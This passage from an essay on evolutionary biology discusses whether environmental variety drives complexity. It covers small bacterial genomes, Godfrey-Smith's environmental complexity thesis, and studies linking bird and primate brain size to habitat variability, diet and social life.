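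Small genomes are also common among free-living ocean bacteria. *Pelagibacter ubique* belongs to one of the most abundant groups of bacteria in the sea. Stephen Giovannoni and colleagues published its genome in 2005 and attributed the genome's small size to selection for efficiency in nutrient-poor water. The population is enormous, so chance loss of genes is a less likely explanation than it is for bacteria that live in insects. A lineage can therefore thrive across a vast habitat while keeping its genome small, which is evidence against a general drive towards complexity. However, this habitat may not be varied, despite its size.

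These cases also show that treating different kinds of complexity as one can be misleading. As *Vidania* came to depend on its host, the insect and its bacteria became more like a single organism with an additional level of parts within parts, so the partnership became more complex when measured by levels. During the same period, the bacterium lost most of its genes and became much simpler when measured by parts.

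Genome loss is also a reason to doubt that a small genome has to hold general rules, because *Vidania* saved space by giving up tasks that its partners could do.

### The environmental complexity thesis

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed the environmental complexity thesis in the 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. It holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity, meaning variety in the conditions it faces. The thesis makes the breadth of an environment part of the explanation of minds, but because it concerns what cognition is for, it does not imply that every varied environment will produce cognition.

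Variety in the environment favors flexible behavior only if an animal can detect it and respond to it. Suppose a bird can look for food under bark or on the ground, and each morning a cue such as the temperature correctly indicates the better place 80 percent of the time. If each place is better on half the days, a bird that follows the cue chooses correctly on 80 percent of days, and one that always searches under bark does so on 50 percent. If bark is better on 90 percent of days, the bird that always searches there is right more often. A flexible bird also needs energy to grow and maintain the nervous tissue that makes it flexible.

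Flexibility does not require abstraction, however, because the bird could switch between two separate habits. Godfrey-Smith's thesis could therefore be right about cognition even if the recursive-abstraction hypothesis is wrong about levels of representation.

### Brain size in birds

Biologists have tested a related idea, the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which says that large brains evolved because flexible behaviour helps animals survive environmental change. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, measured brain volume by filling 4,744 museum skulls from 1,217 species with lead shot. They used 15 years of satellite images to estimate how much plant growth varied within and between years in each species' range. They also measured how long snow covered the ground where resident birds lived.

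Among 835 species that stay in one region all year, those in more variable places had larger brains for their body size. Two scales that combined the environmental measurements together explained about 4 percent of the variation in brain size, after adjusting for body size. An increase of one standard deviation on the main scale went with a brain about 4 percent larger. By comparison, a species twice as heavy as another has a brain about 50 percent larger.

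The association was much stronger in some groups. Environmental variation explained 44 percent of the variation in relative brain size among owls and 19 percent among woodpeckers and their relatives, although these groups contained only 21 and 31 species. The order that includes grouse and pheasants showed no positive association. The overall result was significant even after the researchers allowed for diet, habitat, social life and length of development. But the effect was so small that knowing how variable a bird's environment is hardly helps predict its brain size.

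The correlation also does not show which came first. Large brains might have evolved after birds moved into variable habitats, or birds that already had large brains might have been better at settling there. Sayol and colleagues' reconstruction of the birds' ancestry was consistent with the first explanation, but they could not rule out the second.

Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, used 1,288 non-migratory species to test whether birds evolved large brains before or after moving into variable habitats. They classified each species by brain size relative to body size (large or smaller) and by habitat (variable or stable). They then used the birds' family tree to estimate how often lineages had moved between the four combinations.

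If variable habitats select for large brains, lineages should have acquired large brains more often in variable habitats than in stable ones. The researchers found no support for this at any of the thresholds they used to divide the species. When they divided both brain size and variability at the median, large brains were somewhat more likely to evolve in stable habitats. They did find strong evidence that large-brained lineages were more likely to move from stable habitats into variable ones.

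Large brains do seem to help birds that already live in variable habitats. Fristoe and colleagues used annual bird counts to estimate how much the populations of 126 North American land birds fluctuated. Species with small brains for their body size had less stable populations where the environment varied more, while large-brained species had relatively stable populations everywhere. So natural selection could favour large brains in variable habitats even if most large brains first evolved elsewhere.

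This result is a serious problem for the claim that breadth produced large brains, though the method could have missed gradual changes. A lineage whose brain grew after it entered a variable habitat supports the claim only if its brain grew past the threshold for "large". Fristoe and colleagues reduced the risk of missing such growth by trying several thresholds, but still divided a continuous measurement into two categories.

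Evidence from introduced species also supports the idea that large brains help animals settle in new places. *Smart Moves* (2011) reports that amphibians and reptiles with relatively large brains were more successful after people moved them to new regions, except in Australasia, where smaller-brained species did better. The study suggests that scarce resources there may make a large brain too hard to sustain.

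### Which kind of variety

Fristoe and colleagues measured variation in temperature, rainfall and plant growth. Many parrots and hornbills live in fairly stable climates but still have large brains. The researchers point out that these birds have to find fruit that ripens in different places at different times, which is also a kind of environmental variation. If it counts, the parrots may support the cognitive buffer hypothesis. But Fristoe and colleagues warn against stretching the concept of environmental variation to cover every demand on memory or problem-solving. A definition that broad would make the hypothesis hard to refute.

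Some birds, including grouse, live in variable habitats all year without having large brains, according to *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (2019). WashU's *Big brains or big guts* (2019), a university news article, explains that these birds eat fibrous food that is available even in harsh winters, which requires a large gut, and have many offspring, so their populations can recover after heavy losses. This strategy reduces the effect of the variation on the birds instead of relying on them to learn to respond to it. At least at the level of a lineage, this counts against the idea that a varied environment makes a large brain necessary.

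Other differences between birds may affect brain size more than climate does. In *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, Hardie and Cooney (2022) compared 1,886 species and found that brain size depended strongly on how chicks develop and how the birds forage. They suggest that complex movements while foraging favour larger brains. Such movements require skill more than general concepts.

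### Diet and social life in primates

Research on primates has focused on diet and social life, partly because attempts to link their brain size to seasonal variation have been inconclusive. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 earlier studies with conflicting results. Many had small samples, and they used different statistical methods.

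In their own analysis of 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 percent of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Lineages that moved to more complex social systems tended to evolve larger brains relative to body size, and those that began to eat mainly leaves tended to evolve smaller ones. However, group size had a slight negative effect once the model included mating system, so a larger group did not by itself favour a larger brain.

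The effect of diet on brain size has at least two explanations. Fruit-eaters may need larger brains to remember where and when fruit ripens, or leaf-eaters may have smaller brains because a large digestive system uses energy that could have supported a brain. The first explanation involves a more varied task, while the second involves only how the body divides its energy. Grabowski and colleagues find that their results fit a decrease in leaf-eaters' brain size better than an increase in fruit-eaters' brain size, though they do not rule out that fruit-eating helped large brains to evolve or persist.

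*Why big brains?* (2021) also found that brain size in primates was linked to both diet and social life, though more consistently to diet. In carnivores, the evidence pointed to ecology. The results depend partly on how researchers measure brain size. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses of primates and found that social life was consistently associated with absolute brain volume and with the size of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body.

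Companions could also broaden a primate's data, since each one behaves differently and reacts to what the others do. But a primate could need a larger brain to keep track of them whether it remembers each one separately or forms general concepts such as "ally" and "rival".

### What a larger brain contains

Neural tissue uses a lot of energy. Grabowski and colleagues cite estimates that the human brain accounts for about 20 percent of the body's resting energy use in adults and up to about 66 percent in childhood. Brain size therefore reflects how much energy an animal can spare as well as how useful a larger brain would be. Sayol and colleagues found that migratory birds have smaller brains than residents and that brain size decreases with migration distance. Migrants avoid the variation of a northern winter and also need energy for long flights, and either could explain their smaller brains.

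Even if environmental variety had clearly caused brains to grow, we would not know whether their representations had become more abstract. Fristoe and colleagues acknowledge that relative brain size is an indirect measure of cognitive ability, and it is even less direct as a measure of abstraction. A bird that hides thousands of seeds needs to remember where they are, and extra brain tissue could help it do this without forming any general concept.

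The argument from limited capacity implies that a larger brain could even need abstraction less, because it has room for more special cases. So if species in varied habitats have larger brains, the extra capacity might offset the pressure toward abstraction that comes from the extra variety.

Recordings of brain activity would be more informative. Researchers could apply Bernardi and colleagues' measures, the parallelism score and transfer to new conditions, to any animal that can learn a suitable task. But a bird in a variable habitat also learns from more varied experience, so a difference between wild birds might not be inherited.

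Raising animals in the same conditions can separate these causes. In 2010, Timothy Roth and colleagues hand-raised black-capped chickadees from Alaska, where winters are harsh, alongside others from Kansas. The Alaskan birds were better at solving a new problem, which suggests an inherited difference in how the birds learn or behave. But persistence or boldness could also help a bird solve a problem, so the result doesn't establish that the Alaskan birds formed more abstract representations.
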